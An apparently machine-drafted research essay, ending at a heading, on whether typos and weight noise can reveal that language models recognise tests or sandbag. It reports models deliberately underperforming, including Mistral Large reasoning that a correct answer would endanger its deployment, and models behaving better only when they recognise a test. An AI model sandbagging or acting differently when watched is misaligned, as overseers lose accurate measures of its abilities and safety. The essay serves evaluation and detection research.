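# Direction and selectivity of behaviour change under noisy prompts as evidence of reduced test recognition

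## Two explanations for a changed answer, and what each predicts

Developers and outside researchers test large language models by scoring their replies to a fixed set of prompts. The scores are meant to show what a model can do and how safely it will behave in use, and developers rely on them when deciding whether to release it. The scores are only reliable if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Many current models can tell tests from real use fairly well, so some researchers disguise test prompts, for instance by adding typos, and look for a change in behaviour. But typos also make a prompt harder to understand.

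*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for the typing errors most likely to make a model answer incorrectly. In one example, the program edits the multiple-choice question "Which of these should an objective NOT be?", which has the options A, broad; B, achievable; C, measurable; and D, time-bound. Its first edit deletes one letter, changing the last option to "Tie-bound". Suppose a model correctly answers A to the clean version but answers D to the mistyped one.

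The model may have misread the option. Nobody describes an objective as "tie-bound", so D now looks like the odd one out. Or the model may treat students and examiners differently. The lettered options and flawless spelling may have marked the clean prompt as an exam question, while the typo made it look like something a student typed in a hurry. For this question, misreading is far more plausible, since it is hard to see why a model would try harder at a management quiz when someone is testing it. If the question were instead about growing a dangerous virus, and the mistyped version got the better answer, the second explanation would become more plausible.

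### Terms

Test recognition, usually called evaluation awareness in the research literature, is when a model takes a prompt to be part of a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the capability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, separate from the propensity to act on what the model has noticed. The study measured this capability by showing models transcripts and asking closed questions about where they came from. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A model that can answer the question when asked may still never raise it unprompted, so we can infer little from these scores about what happens during a test.

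Input noise means surface changes to a prompt, such as typos, odd casing or stray characters, that leave its meaning recoverable by a human reader. Gan and colleagues allowed typos that hit a neighbouring key, double a letter, drop a letter or add a space. Typos in numbers can make the meaning unrecoverable. If 30 is mistyped as 39, the sum changes and the reader can't tell, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) barred their typo generator from changing numbers in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*.

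Comprehension loss is a fall in how well the model understands what prompts ask, averaged over many prompts. Models read text in tokens, which are words or familiar pieces of words, and one known cause of comprehension loss is that a typo can break a familiar token into several rare ones. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a maths question that grew from 48 tokens to 63 under keyboard errors. The model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the question. A comprehension failure is a single response that shows the model did not understand the request, and it is easiest to spot when the model writes out its working. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, a question about how many novels a woman wrote had "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has", and the model's steps swapped this year's novels with last year's.

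Sandbagging is when a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. People usually worry about it on tests of dangerous skills, where a high score might lead the developer to restrict or retrain the model. Sandbagging is easy to confuse with under-elicitation, which is when a model unintentionally scores below its ability, for example because of a poor prompt or output format. In both cases, changing the prompt can raise the score.

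Researchers also look for test recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a prompt looks like a test, from those numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction, v. The score of a new prompt with activations a is the projection a · v, and a lower score means a more test-like prompt. At the best layer, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested,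 but at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than chance. So a probe can detect test recognition, but noisily, and a researcher has to choose the layer carefully.

Steering adds a vector along the same kind of direction to a model's activations while it runs, to strengthen or weaken the property that the direction represents. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side, models generally talked more about being tested. At large strengths some models broke down, and Qwen3-32B returned empty replies. Steering can therefore damage a model's general performance much as typos can, so a change in behaviour under strong steering has the same two possible explanations as a change under noise.

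### The argument and its unstated premises

Two features of a behaviour change do the work in the argument. Its direction is its sign: a score that rises, or a refusal rate that falls. Its selectivity is the degree to which the change stays within tasks where being tested could matter to the model, compared with control tasks. A control task is as hard to read and solve as the task of interest, but gives the model no reason to act differently when tested. The argument then runs:

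1. Comprehension loss lowers performance on every task.
2. Lost test recognition changes only behaviour that depended on test recognition.
3. So a selective change, or a rise in score, points to lost test recognition.

This has real appeal. It needs no access to the model's internals, and it turns a vague suspicion into something a researcher can count. But the conclusion does not follow from the first two lines alone. It also needs the following:

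4. Comprehension loss is about equally large on every task.
5. Nothing else that noise does is selective or raises scores.
6. The noise lowers test recognition in the first place.

Premise 4 is false in general, since Zhao and colleagues found that typos hurt models' performance more on multi-step reasoning than on simple language inference. Premise 1 could be true and the pattern still be selective. If the task of interest is more robust than the control task, performance on it will drop less even if motives play no part.

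Premise 5 has at least one clear counterexample. The post *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* reports that typos raised the coding scores of Anthropic's small Haiku models, on one benchmark only. The scores rose because the typos changed how the models laid out their answers and the grading program read only the last block of code. With harmful requests, a model may have learned to refuse partly from the familiar spelling of certain words, so noise could keep it from recognising the harm while leaving the task understandable. Harmful answers would then become more common even if the model's view of whether it was in a test had not changed.

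The evidence on premise 6 is mixed. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* used one Claude model to rewrite competition maths questions as a student's plea for homework help, then asked another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the text came from a test. Sonnet 4.5 mostly stopped saying yes, but the rewriting added slang and an invented backstory as well as typos, so it is unknown how much of the change was due to typos. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes a similar attempt on tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. It reports only limited results from making prompts less formal, adding occasional typos and making several other changes.

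Noise might even raise test recognition. Sonnet occasionally remarked on the mismatch between the student's sloppy prose and the perfectly typeset formulas. A prompt with an error in every sixth word also looks more like a test of robustness to typos than a message from someone in a hurry. I expect light, natural errors to disguise a test better than heavy ones, but none of these experiments varied the amount of noise on its own while measuring recognition.

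### Predictions for four kinds of task

If the premises hold, the two explanations make different predictions. In the table, harmful compliance means that the model understands a harmful request and gives usable help.

| Kind of task | If noise causes comprehension loss | If noise lowers test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capability (school maths, reading questions) | Score falls | No change in correctness |
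| Dangerous capability (questions about making a pathogen, say) | Score falls about as much as on an equally hard ordinary task | Score rises if the model had been sandbagging; otherwise no change |
| Harmful requests | Harmful compliance falls, with more confused or off-topic replies | Harmful compliance rises if the model had been on its best behaviour; otherwise no change |
| Harmless requests | Fewer useful replies | No change, or fewer needless refusals if being tested had made the model overcautious |

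The first row specifies "correctness" because test recognition can alter other features of a response. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that test-like wording lengthened the written reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B by hundreds to thousands of characters but improved accuracy only slightly and inconsistently. If a grader is sensitive to length or layout, such a change in style could change the score.

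In the third row, a count of refusals could not replace harmful compliance, because refusals can decrease under either explanation. A model that cannot make out a garbled request for a weapon recipe may fail to refuse it because it did not notice what the request was about, and then write something useless. A model that does not understand the request is less likely to give usable help.

All the entries in the right-hand column depend on what the model was doing while it recognised the test. A model that was sandbagging scores higher once it stops recognising the test, while one that was on its best behaviour becomes less safe. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports the second effect from work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Removing test recognition increased covert harmful behaviour, and injecting it reduced such behaviour.

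A third sort of model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Such models may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour, and another by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats as separate questions whether a model detects a test and whether detection changes its safety-relevant behaviour. So if noise leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may still have stopped recognising the test.

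Losing test recognition can also change behaviour in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it realises that actions in a simulation have no consequences, so losing test recognition would make it safer. They also note that a model may cheat on a capability test by exploiting the knowledge that it is a test. That model's score would fall under noise, just as comprehension loss predicts. A researcher who wants to use direction as evidence therefore needs independent reason to think that, without noise, the model was sandbagging or behaving well for the examiners.

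### Measuring selectivity

The natural measure of selectivity is the difference in differences, which is the change on the task of interest minus the change on the control task:

DiD = (noisy score − clean score, task of interest) − (noisy score − clean score, control task)

The subtraction removes any effect the noise has equally on both tasks. If noise stops a model from sandbagging on dangerous-capability questions, the DiD should be positive. It can be positive even when the raw score falls, because the recovered ability may only partly offset the loss of comprehension.

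Zhu and colleagues' results supply numbers for an example. They introduced a neighbouring-key error into one word in ten and tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Its accuracy went from 87.8% to 80.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 84.5% to 70.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With BoolQ as the task of interest and GSM8K as the control:

DiD = (80.3 − 87.8) − (70.6 − 84.5) = −7.5 + 13.9 = +6.4 points

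A model that had stopped sandbagging would also change in this direction, but neither benchmark gives the model any evident reason to hide its ability. If premise 4 is false, that alone could explain the full 6.4-point change.

The result depends on the scale too. Guessing gets about 50% of yes-or-no questions right but almost none of GSM8K's, where the model has to produce a number. Qwen lost about 20% of its margin over guessing on BoolQ (7.5 of 37.8 points) and about 16% on GSM8K (13.9 of 84.5 points), so on this scale BoolQ looks more fragile and the sign of the DiD reverses. A control task should therefore match the task of interest in answer format and clean accuracy as well as in reading difficulty. Even then, it would be wise to compare several control tasks with each other first, to see how large a DiD appears when test recognition plays no part.

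A rise in the raw score is better evidence against comprehension loss than a positive DiD is. Comprehension loss can produce a positive DiD by lowering one score more than another, but it does not raise the raw score. A rise is no better than a positive DiD as evidence against a change in answer format, which can raise the raw score as easily as lower it.

### How much a pattern counts as evidence

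It is tempting to reason that lost test recognition predicts a selective rise, that a selective rise occurred, and that lost test recognition is therefore the explanation. What matters is how much more probable the rise is under that explanation than under its rivals. Let L be the explanation by lost test recognition and R all the rivals together. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of L after the result = odds of L before × P(pattern given L) / P(pattern given R)

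The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. At 1 the pattern is worthless as evidence, however neatly L predicts it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a selective rise has a probability of 0.6 under L and 0.02 under comprehension loss. If comprehension loss is the only rival, the ratio is 30, which would raise the odds of L from 1 to 10 to 3 to 1. Starting odds of 1 to 10 seem reasonable because L requires both that the noise lowered test recognition and that the model had been sandbagging.

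A second rival explanation is that the answer format changed in a way the grader happens to score higher. If this explanation has only a tenth of the weight within R but produces a selective rise half the time, the probability of the pattern under R becomes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. The ratio then drops to about 9, and the odds of L end slightly below even. The evidence loses most of its force because this rival, though unlikely, predicts the pattern much better than comprehension loss does. Ruling out comprehension loss, the argument's main focus, can therefore leave the question open. Checking the grader by hand may be more useful than running another thousand noisy prompts.

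The numerator can shrink too. If L allows the score to rise, fall or stay the same, depending on what the model was doing, the probability under L must be divided among those three outcomes. With equal shares, a rise gets one third instead of 0.6, and the ratio in the example falls again, from about 9 to about 5. A researcher avoids this loss by committing to a direction before the experiment, based on separate evidence about how that model behaves when it recognises a test.

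## Typos on ordinary benchmarks and in patients' messages

Comprehension loss can look selective even when test recognition is not involved, as Qwen3.5-9B's scores on BoolQ and GSM8K showed. Results from more tasks and models show how large this misleading gap can be and what it depends on.

### Losses by task

Zhao and colleagues built a typo generator called MulTypo and used it to test 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with three sizes per family, each before and after instruction tuning (training that teaches a model to follow requests). The user sets a typo rate, such as 10% of words. The program picks words, favouring long ones, and chooses a position in each, never the first letter. It then replaces the letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, inserts an extra letter, drops the letter, or swaps two adjacent letters. It only swaps letters that a touch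 typist would hit with different hands. English readers judged 10 of its 15 sample sentences natural on average, compared with about 5 of 15 from a program that didn't use the keyboard layout.

Typos had the least effect on language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's scores barely changed when 10% of words had typos, and even OLMo lost less than 10 points at 70%. Scores fell most on school maths, where Qwen dropped from about 40 to about 27 at the 70% rate. MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, so corrupted figures cannot fully explain the drop.

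Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make models more robust to typos. The tuned Gemma models' scores on school maths fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of words had typos. At the 10% rate, the smallest tuned Gemma lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. But the smallest started at about 24 and the largest at about 61, so each lost a little over 2 points. Whether the largest model counts as more robust therefore depends on whether the loss is measured as a percentage or in points.

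Zhu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with simpler noise. Keyboard noise replaces one letter of a word with one from a neighbouring key, a character swap exchanges two adjacent letters, and filler insertion adds expressions such as "um". They altered 5, 10, 20 or 30% of words. The table shows percentage accuracy under keyboard noise, averaged over the four models.

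| Task | Guessing | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 50 | 86 | 81 | 77 | 67 | 56 |
| PIQA (which of two household methods works) | 50 | 80 | 71 | 63 | 53 | 49 |
| HellaSwag (which of four endings fits) | 25 | 62 | 51 | 48 | 38 | 29 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | about 0 | 69 | 62 | 56 | 38 | 19 |

The ranking of tasks by fragility changes with the amount of noise. Zhu and colleagues call GSM8K the most vulnerable task, and at the 30% rate it loses 50 points while the others lose about 30. At 5% and 10%, however, PIQA and HellaSwag lose more points than GSM8K.

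The difference in differences also changes with the kind of noise. At the 10% rate, keyboard noise causes an average loss of 13 points on GSM8K and 9 on BoolQ, while character swaps cause average losses of 24 and 7. With BoolQ as the task of interest and GSM8K as the control, the difference in differences is therefore about +4 for keyboard noise and +17 for character swaps. Filler words lower scores by less than 5 points on every task at every rate.

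In Zhao and colleagues' results for one Gemma model, the loss also depended on the task and the kind of typo. Raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered the school maths score by 15 points with MulTypo's typos and by 35 with typos generated without regard to keyboard layout. On language inference, the drops were 13 and 16 points respectively. Researchers therefore cannot take an expected comprehension loss from another study. They have to test the control task with the same noise, at the same rate, as the task of interest.

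Scores sometimes rise slightly with typos, too. The Gemma models' average score in English went from 56.4 to 57.5 with typos in 10% of words. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o went from 42% to 50% on GSM8K under keyboard noise when it had to answer without writing out its working. That test had only 100 questions, so chance could easily produce the gap. If the questions had been about pathogens, an 8-point rise might have been mistaken for evidence that the model had stopped sandbagging.

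### Why the losses are uneven

If someone types "expkains" for "explains", the word may reach the model as "exp", "k" and "ains", and the model has to infer the intended word from pieces that rarely occur together.

Splitting words into unusual tokens does not always hurt performance. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) kept the spelling the same and changed only how words were split, for example by feeding in "probable" as "prob" and "able". During training, the model's internal representations of the two versions grew closer in every layer except the last. On some problems, the model failed less often with the unusual split. Part of that improvement may come from how tokens were chosen, because the model picked the most likely next token at each step after an unusual split but sampled at random after the normal one.

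Zhu and colleagues explain the damage from typos through attention, the mechanism by which a model weights other tokens as it processes each one. The pieces of misspelt words often receive more than their share of attention. With swaps in 30% of words, these pieces received 17% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. Reducing that attention lowered accuracy by up to 31 points on GSM8K, which suggests that the models were using the pieces to reconstruct the words. Restoring the clean attention pattern while leaving the misspelt tokens in place also lowered accuracy in three of the four models. Restoring both the attention pattern and the tokens recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four.

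The evidence that errors come from broken tokens rather than longer prompts is more mixed. On 500 GSM8K questions, Llama scored 64.2% with keyboard noise and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a gap well within sampling error. It scored 68.2% with swaps, which broke up the text just as much as keyboard noise. A regression over 4,160 answers links broken tokens to new errors, even after adjusting for length. But it pools all four noise rates, so the number of broken tokens may partly reflect the total amount of noise.

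Attention cannot explain why some tasks lose more accuracy than others. In Llama, broken pieces drew less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but GSM8K lost more accuracy. Redundancy is a better explanation. A passage about a historical figure may give several clues to a yes-or-no answer, whereas a maths problem usually gives each quantity once. Zhu and colleagues put swaps in 10% of the words in GSM8K questions that models had answered correctly without them. 77% of the answers became wrong if a swap altered a number, and 33% if not. In their experiment on maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added, swaps in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21 points, and swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5.

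Typos can do much less damage when a text repeats its facts. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of becoming unreadable to the model, independently of the others, and a problem depends on ten facts. If each fact rests on one word, the model can read all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the text gives each fact twice, in separate words, the model loses a fact only when both words are unreadable, so it can read all ten with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real models can read many misspelt words, so actual losses are smaller, but tasks with little repetition will still tend to lose more.

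A changed digit does not count as input noise, so a study of comprehension loss should keep typos out of numbers, chemical formulas and lines of code, or count errors in them separately.

Long reasoning seems to make typos more harmful. Keyboard noise lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points with its reasoning mode on and 9.3 with it off, although its scores on clean text were almost the same in both modes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in a longer chain of reasoning, later steps build on an early misreading instead of correcting it. They used only 100 questions per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a short quiz is a poor control for a dangerous-capability test that requires many steps of reasoning.

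### Advice to patients

Noise in a benchmark question mostly lowers the score, but noise in a patient's message can shift medical advice towards more care or less, so advice is a closer analogue of the behaviour that safety tests measure. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts intact. They swapped the patient's gender or removed it, made the tone hesitant or "colorful" (with words like "wow" and "really"), and changed full stops to exclamation marks. They also added typos or stray spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. The typos affected 3% of characters, or roughly one five-letter word in seven.

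The messages were questions from cancer patients, with computer-written case summaries, and posts from a health forum on Reddit. Four models, including GPT-4, answered them. A smaller model then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other resource. Answers vary from run to run even for the same message, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows what remained for advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

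| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as the other alterations did, but with little sign of a consistent direction. Their clearest directional effect was on clinic visits, where changes towards less care rose by 1.9 points. Lower case, which leaves every letter legible, had a larger effect on both questions. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness and warn against expecting any particular alteration to shift advice in a reliable direction.

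Another of their findings resembles the pattern that the argument attributes to lost test recognition. Across these messages, overall accuracy did not change, but models more often told patients to manage at home when clinicians judged that they needed more care. This error increased by 4.1 points on average. The experiment did not measure test recognition, so it cannot confirm or exclude the possibility that the models gave riskier advice because they no longer recognised a test.

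Accuracy did fall in a second experiment, which tested diagnosis from written cases. Typos lowered it by about 7 points, but swapping the patient's gender lowered it slightly more, in cases chosen because gender should not matter. A gender swap does not make a text harder to read, so the 7-point drop from typos probably does not measure comprehension loss alone.

Under most of the alterations, models changed their advice about clinic visits more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly stopped recommending that women see a clinician. With stray spaces, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice on managing at home changed more often for men in several conditions, but models more often wrongly told women to manage at home.

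### What spelling suggests about the writer

These differences suggest a rival explanation that involves neither comprehension loss nor test recognition. Spelling and tone carry information about the writer. A doctor who receives a message with no capitals and stray spaces may think the writer is young, in a hurry or new to the language, and adjust the advice. A model trained on human writing could have learned to do the same.

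Gourabathina and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They removed the gender markers from messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The gaps in advice between patients the model guessed were female and male resembled those between actual women and men. Models can evidently pick up unstated cues about a patient, and their advice varies with their guesses. But the guesses might rest on symptoms, which should affect the advice. The researchers chose typos and stray spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, but did not check whether the models made that association.

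If models do infer things about the writer from typos, noise will produce changes that are both selective and directional, because who is asking often matters for good advice but not for arithmetic. The same problem could arise with noisy harmful requests, since a model might judge a careless speller less capable of doing damage.

Reduced test recognition and inference about the writer are hard to separate as explanations, because recognising a test is partly a judgement about who wrote the prompt. Typos might make a message look both less like an exam question and more like the work of a patient with little schooling. Researchers could describe the writer the same way in the clean and noisy versions, for instance as a nurse typing with one hand in a cast. If the shift in advice then disappears, inference about the writer becomes the more likely cause. The description could also make the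 prompt look more or less like a test, so researchers would need to measure test recognition with and without it.

### Floors and ceilings

Scores that start near the top or bottom of their range can make an effect look selective when it isn't. In the table of keyboard noise, PIQA loses 4 points between the 20% and 30% rates and GSM8K loses 19, a difference in differences of +15 with PIQA as the task of interest. PIQA looks almost immune only because it has already reached 50%, the score expected from guessing. Between clean text and the 5% rate, PIQA loses 9 points and GSM8K loses 7, so the sign reverses.

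Floor effects are a particular problem in tests for sandbagging. A model that knows almost nothing about pathogens might score 27% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, and 80% on an ordinary biology test in the same format. If noise removes a quarter of its margin over guessing on both tests, the pathogen score drops to 26.5% and the biology score to about 66%, for a difference in differences of about +13 points. The researcher would see the dangerous-capability score barely change while the control score fell sharply, even though the model was not sandbagging.

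When a model gives the same recommendation to almost every patient, random changes can look like a trend. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models with medical students on similar patient messages. The models advised almost nobody to manage at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. Suppose a model recommends a test for 95 patients out of 100, and noise reverses each decision with a probability of 10%. On average, 9.5 patients lose their test and 0.5 gain one. The total falls from 95 to 86, which looks like a shift towards less care even though the noise is equally likely to reverse either decision.

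The same imbalance affects one of that study's main conclusions, that changes of gender and style affect models more than clinicians. Gourabathina and colleagues based it on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one. A model that recommends self-care to 5% of patients and never changes its answer scores only 0.29 bits, because its answers are so predictable. A clinician who recommends it to half of all patients and reverses one decision in ten scores 0.53 bits, and so counts as more stable despite being less consistent. Models may still be more sensitive than clinicians, but better evidence would be a count of reversed decisions, compared with how many reversals occur anyway in repeated runs.

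### Matching the control task

A researcher can still use the difference in differences, but only with a control task that would lose about as much to noise as the task of interest. That means matching at least four things:

- Reading difficulty, including how often the text repeats what the answer depends on and how many exact symbols it contains. A dense laboratory protocol needs a control such as a harmless protocol, because an encyclopaedia passage would be too forgiving.
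- Answer format, because it sets the score that guessing would earn and, as with the Haiku models' coding scores, noise can change how a grader reads the reply.
- Length, both of the prompt and of the working needed. At a fixed rate, a 200-word prompt gets four times as many typos as a 50-word one, and a long solution gives a misreading more chances to spread.
- Baseline score, so that both tasks have similar room to fall and to rise.

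Matching a control on baseline score is awkward because a sandbagging model's clean score is lower than its ability. A control with the same score will be too hard, while one of the right difficulty will start from a higher score and have further to fall. Using both would be sensible. With the score-matched control, an honest model that doesn't know the answers should show a difference in differences near zero, because both of its scores are close to the floor. The difficulty-matched control shows how much noise lowers the accuracy of a model that is trying, and so how much recovered ability the noise might be masking. Researchers could choose this control by comparing how people, or models they have no reason to suspect of sandbagging, score on the two tasks.

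## Noise in the weights of sandbagging models

The typo studies described so far used models with no known reason to underperform deliberately. They could show how far noise lowers scores, but not whether disrupting a sandbagging model can raise its score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, using models they knew to be underperforming. They added noise to the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns a prompt into a reply, and left the prompts unchanged.

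### The experiment

Tice and colleagues expected that random changes to an honest model's weights would almost never make it much better. In a sandbagging model, the same changes might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance while leaving some of the model's ability intact, in which case its score would rise before it fell.

Each test had five steps:

1. Score the unaltered model on a benchmark. This is the baseline, b.
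2. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Score the altered model on the same questions.
4. Repeat with fresh random numbers at about 100 noise levels, raising σ in steps of 0.0001 up to 0.01. Above that level the models became incoherent.
5. Run the whole sweep five times and keep the highest score, m.

The improvement ratio is m / b. A model that scores 50% unaltered and 60% in its best altered version has a ratio of 1.2.

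The experiment covered three kinds of sandbagging. In the first, the system prompt (the instructions before the question) told the model to underperform. On multiple-choice tests, it told the Llama and Mistral models to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, and it told the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority wrong for the good of humanity.

The second kind used password-locked models, which their developers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The same model, when given the password, served as the honest version.

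In the third, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, received a system prompt asking for its best work, and nobody told it to underperform. Before each school maths problem, it saw a note from its developers saying that if it scored above 5% on arithmetic, they would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of the subject. In the control version, the note said they would not deploy it if it scored below 95%.

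The table shows some of the ratios. AI2 is a set of grade-school science questions, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

| Model and test | Kind of sandbagging | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Prompted | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-8B, WMDP | Prompted | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | Prompted | 1.14 | 1.80 |
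| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Prompted | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | Password-locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | No instruction | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Wherever Tice and colleagues had enough runs for a significance test, the sandbagging version had the higher ratio. They also trained a small classifier to label models as honest or sandbagging from the ratio alone, and it was about 96% accurate on models it had not seen in training.

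The researchers also checked whether the wording of the sandbagging prompts mattered. They told Llama-8B to get at most x% of its answers right, varying only x. Without a limit, the model scored about 75%. For every x below 70, noise improved performance by more than 10%.

The Mistral Large result is the closest to the case that worries evaluators, because the model had a reason to underperform but was not told to. Unaltered, it solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two of the altered versions solved all 30. In its written working on one problem it got wrong, the unaltered model reasoned that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give an incorrect one. The two perfect runs contained no mention of the note.

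This perfect score was a single measurement on 30 problems, but luck is a poor explanation for it. If noise had left the model with a two-thirds chance on each problem, the probability of solving all 30 would be (2/3)^30, or about 1 in 190,000. Even in 500 attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score would be less than 1%.

Typo studies also need a control task that is as hard to read as the task of interest, and the two versions of the note provide one, because the questions are the same and only the incentive differs. Noise raised the score by 33 points with the note with a penalty for success. With the control note, the noisy score was 1.08 times the original, a rise of at most about 7 points because scores cannot exceed 100%. The effect of noise therefore differed by at least about 26 points between the two versions. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since the control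 score had little room to rise, but the gap between the two unaltered scores already shows that the incentive mattered.

### Why honest models have ratios above 1

Honest Llama-8B's ratio of 1.14 on GSM8K may reflect chance rather than a real improvement in maths, because the ratio compares the best of about 500 scores measured with noise to a single score measured without it.

Suppose an honest model gets 60 questions right out of 100. Light noise leaves most of its answers unchanged, but on 20 questions the choice is so close that the model gets each one right half the time. Its score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 points. Suppose also that only 100 of the 500 runs use noise light enough to leave the model's ability intact. The best of 100 independent runs will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly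 65.6. The ratio of that score to the original 60 is 1.09, even though the noise did not improve the model's ability.

Dividing by the baseline adds to the problem, because the same gain produces a larger ratio when the baseline is lower. A model that starts at 30 and has the same 20 close questions would gain the same 5.6 points by luck, but its ratio would be 1.19. Sandbagging lowers a model's baseline, so sandbagging models would tend to have higher ratios than honest models even if noise recovered none of their hidden ability. This effect may fully account for Llama-8B's ratio of 1.18 on WMDP, but Mistral-7B's 2.48 on the same test is far too large to explain this way.

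Tice and colleagues argue that the rises are distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without an honest version of the model for comparison, which an evaluator would not have in practice. But the evidence supports this claim only for the larger ratios. The ratios for honest Llama-8B on GSM8K and sandbagging Llama-8B on WMDP differ by only 0.04, and they suspect that their classifier produced false positives on the honest model's GSM8K results.

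A researcher can easily remove the selection bias by choosing the best altered version on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. If its first score was luck, the second will fall back to the usual level, but if noise has disrupted sandbagging, the improvement should persist because the altered weights are the same in both tests. Tests with typos need the same precaution, because a researcher who tries many noise rates and random seeds and reports the best score will find rises in honest models too.

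Tice and colleagues also drew 100 sets of random numbers at the best noise level for three model and benchmark pairs, and found that the best score kept improving as they drew more. This is useful for recovering as much performance as possible, but it is weaker evidence of sandbagging because more draws increase the selection bias.

### Sandbagging and under-elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried the method on harder cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to work out which two. It classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two once it could train them.

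After the contest, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers added noise to the weights of the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar's best altered version scored 1.25 times its baseline on a set of reasoning puzzles and on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science. But scores often rose under noise even when the prompt contained the password and the model was no longer sandbagging.

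The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied widely around these averages, by 0.116 and 0.076 respectively. If those figures are standard deviations and the ratios roughly follow bell curves, a random ratio from a task with sandbagging exceeds one from a task without sandbagging only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method does not separate sandbagging from benign under-elicitation.

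The method did work on models that the institute had told to underperform, with ratios of around 2. Prompted sandbagging may be easier to disrupt because it depends on the model continuing to follow an unusual instruction. But the password-locked models in the earlier study had ratios of 3 and 5, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

The amount of hidden ability also limits the ratio. On Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points. A model that scores 40% and hides another 13 points can reach a ratio of only 53/40, or 1.33, even if noise recovers all of them. DeepSeek-7B's ratio of 5 required a baseline of 20% or less. On a dangerous-capability test, 13 points might separate a model that falls short of a safety threshold from one that crosses it, yet produce a ratio not much above what an honest model could get by luck.

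#### Honest models that improve

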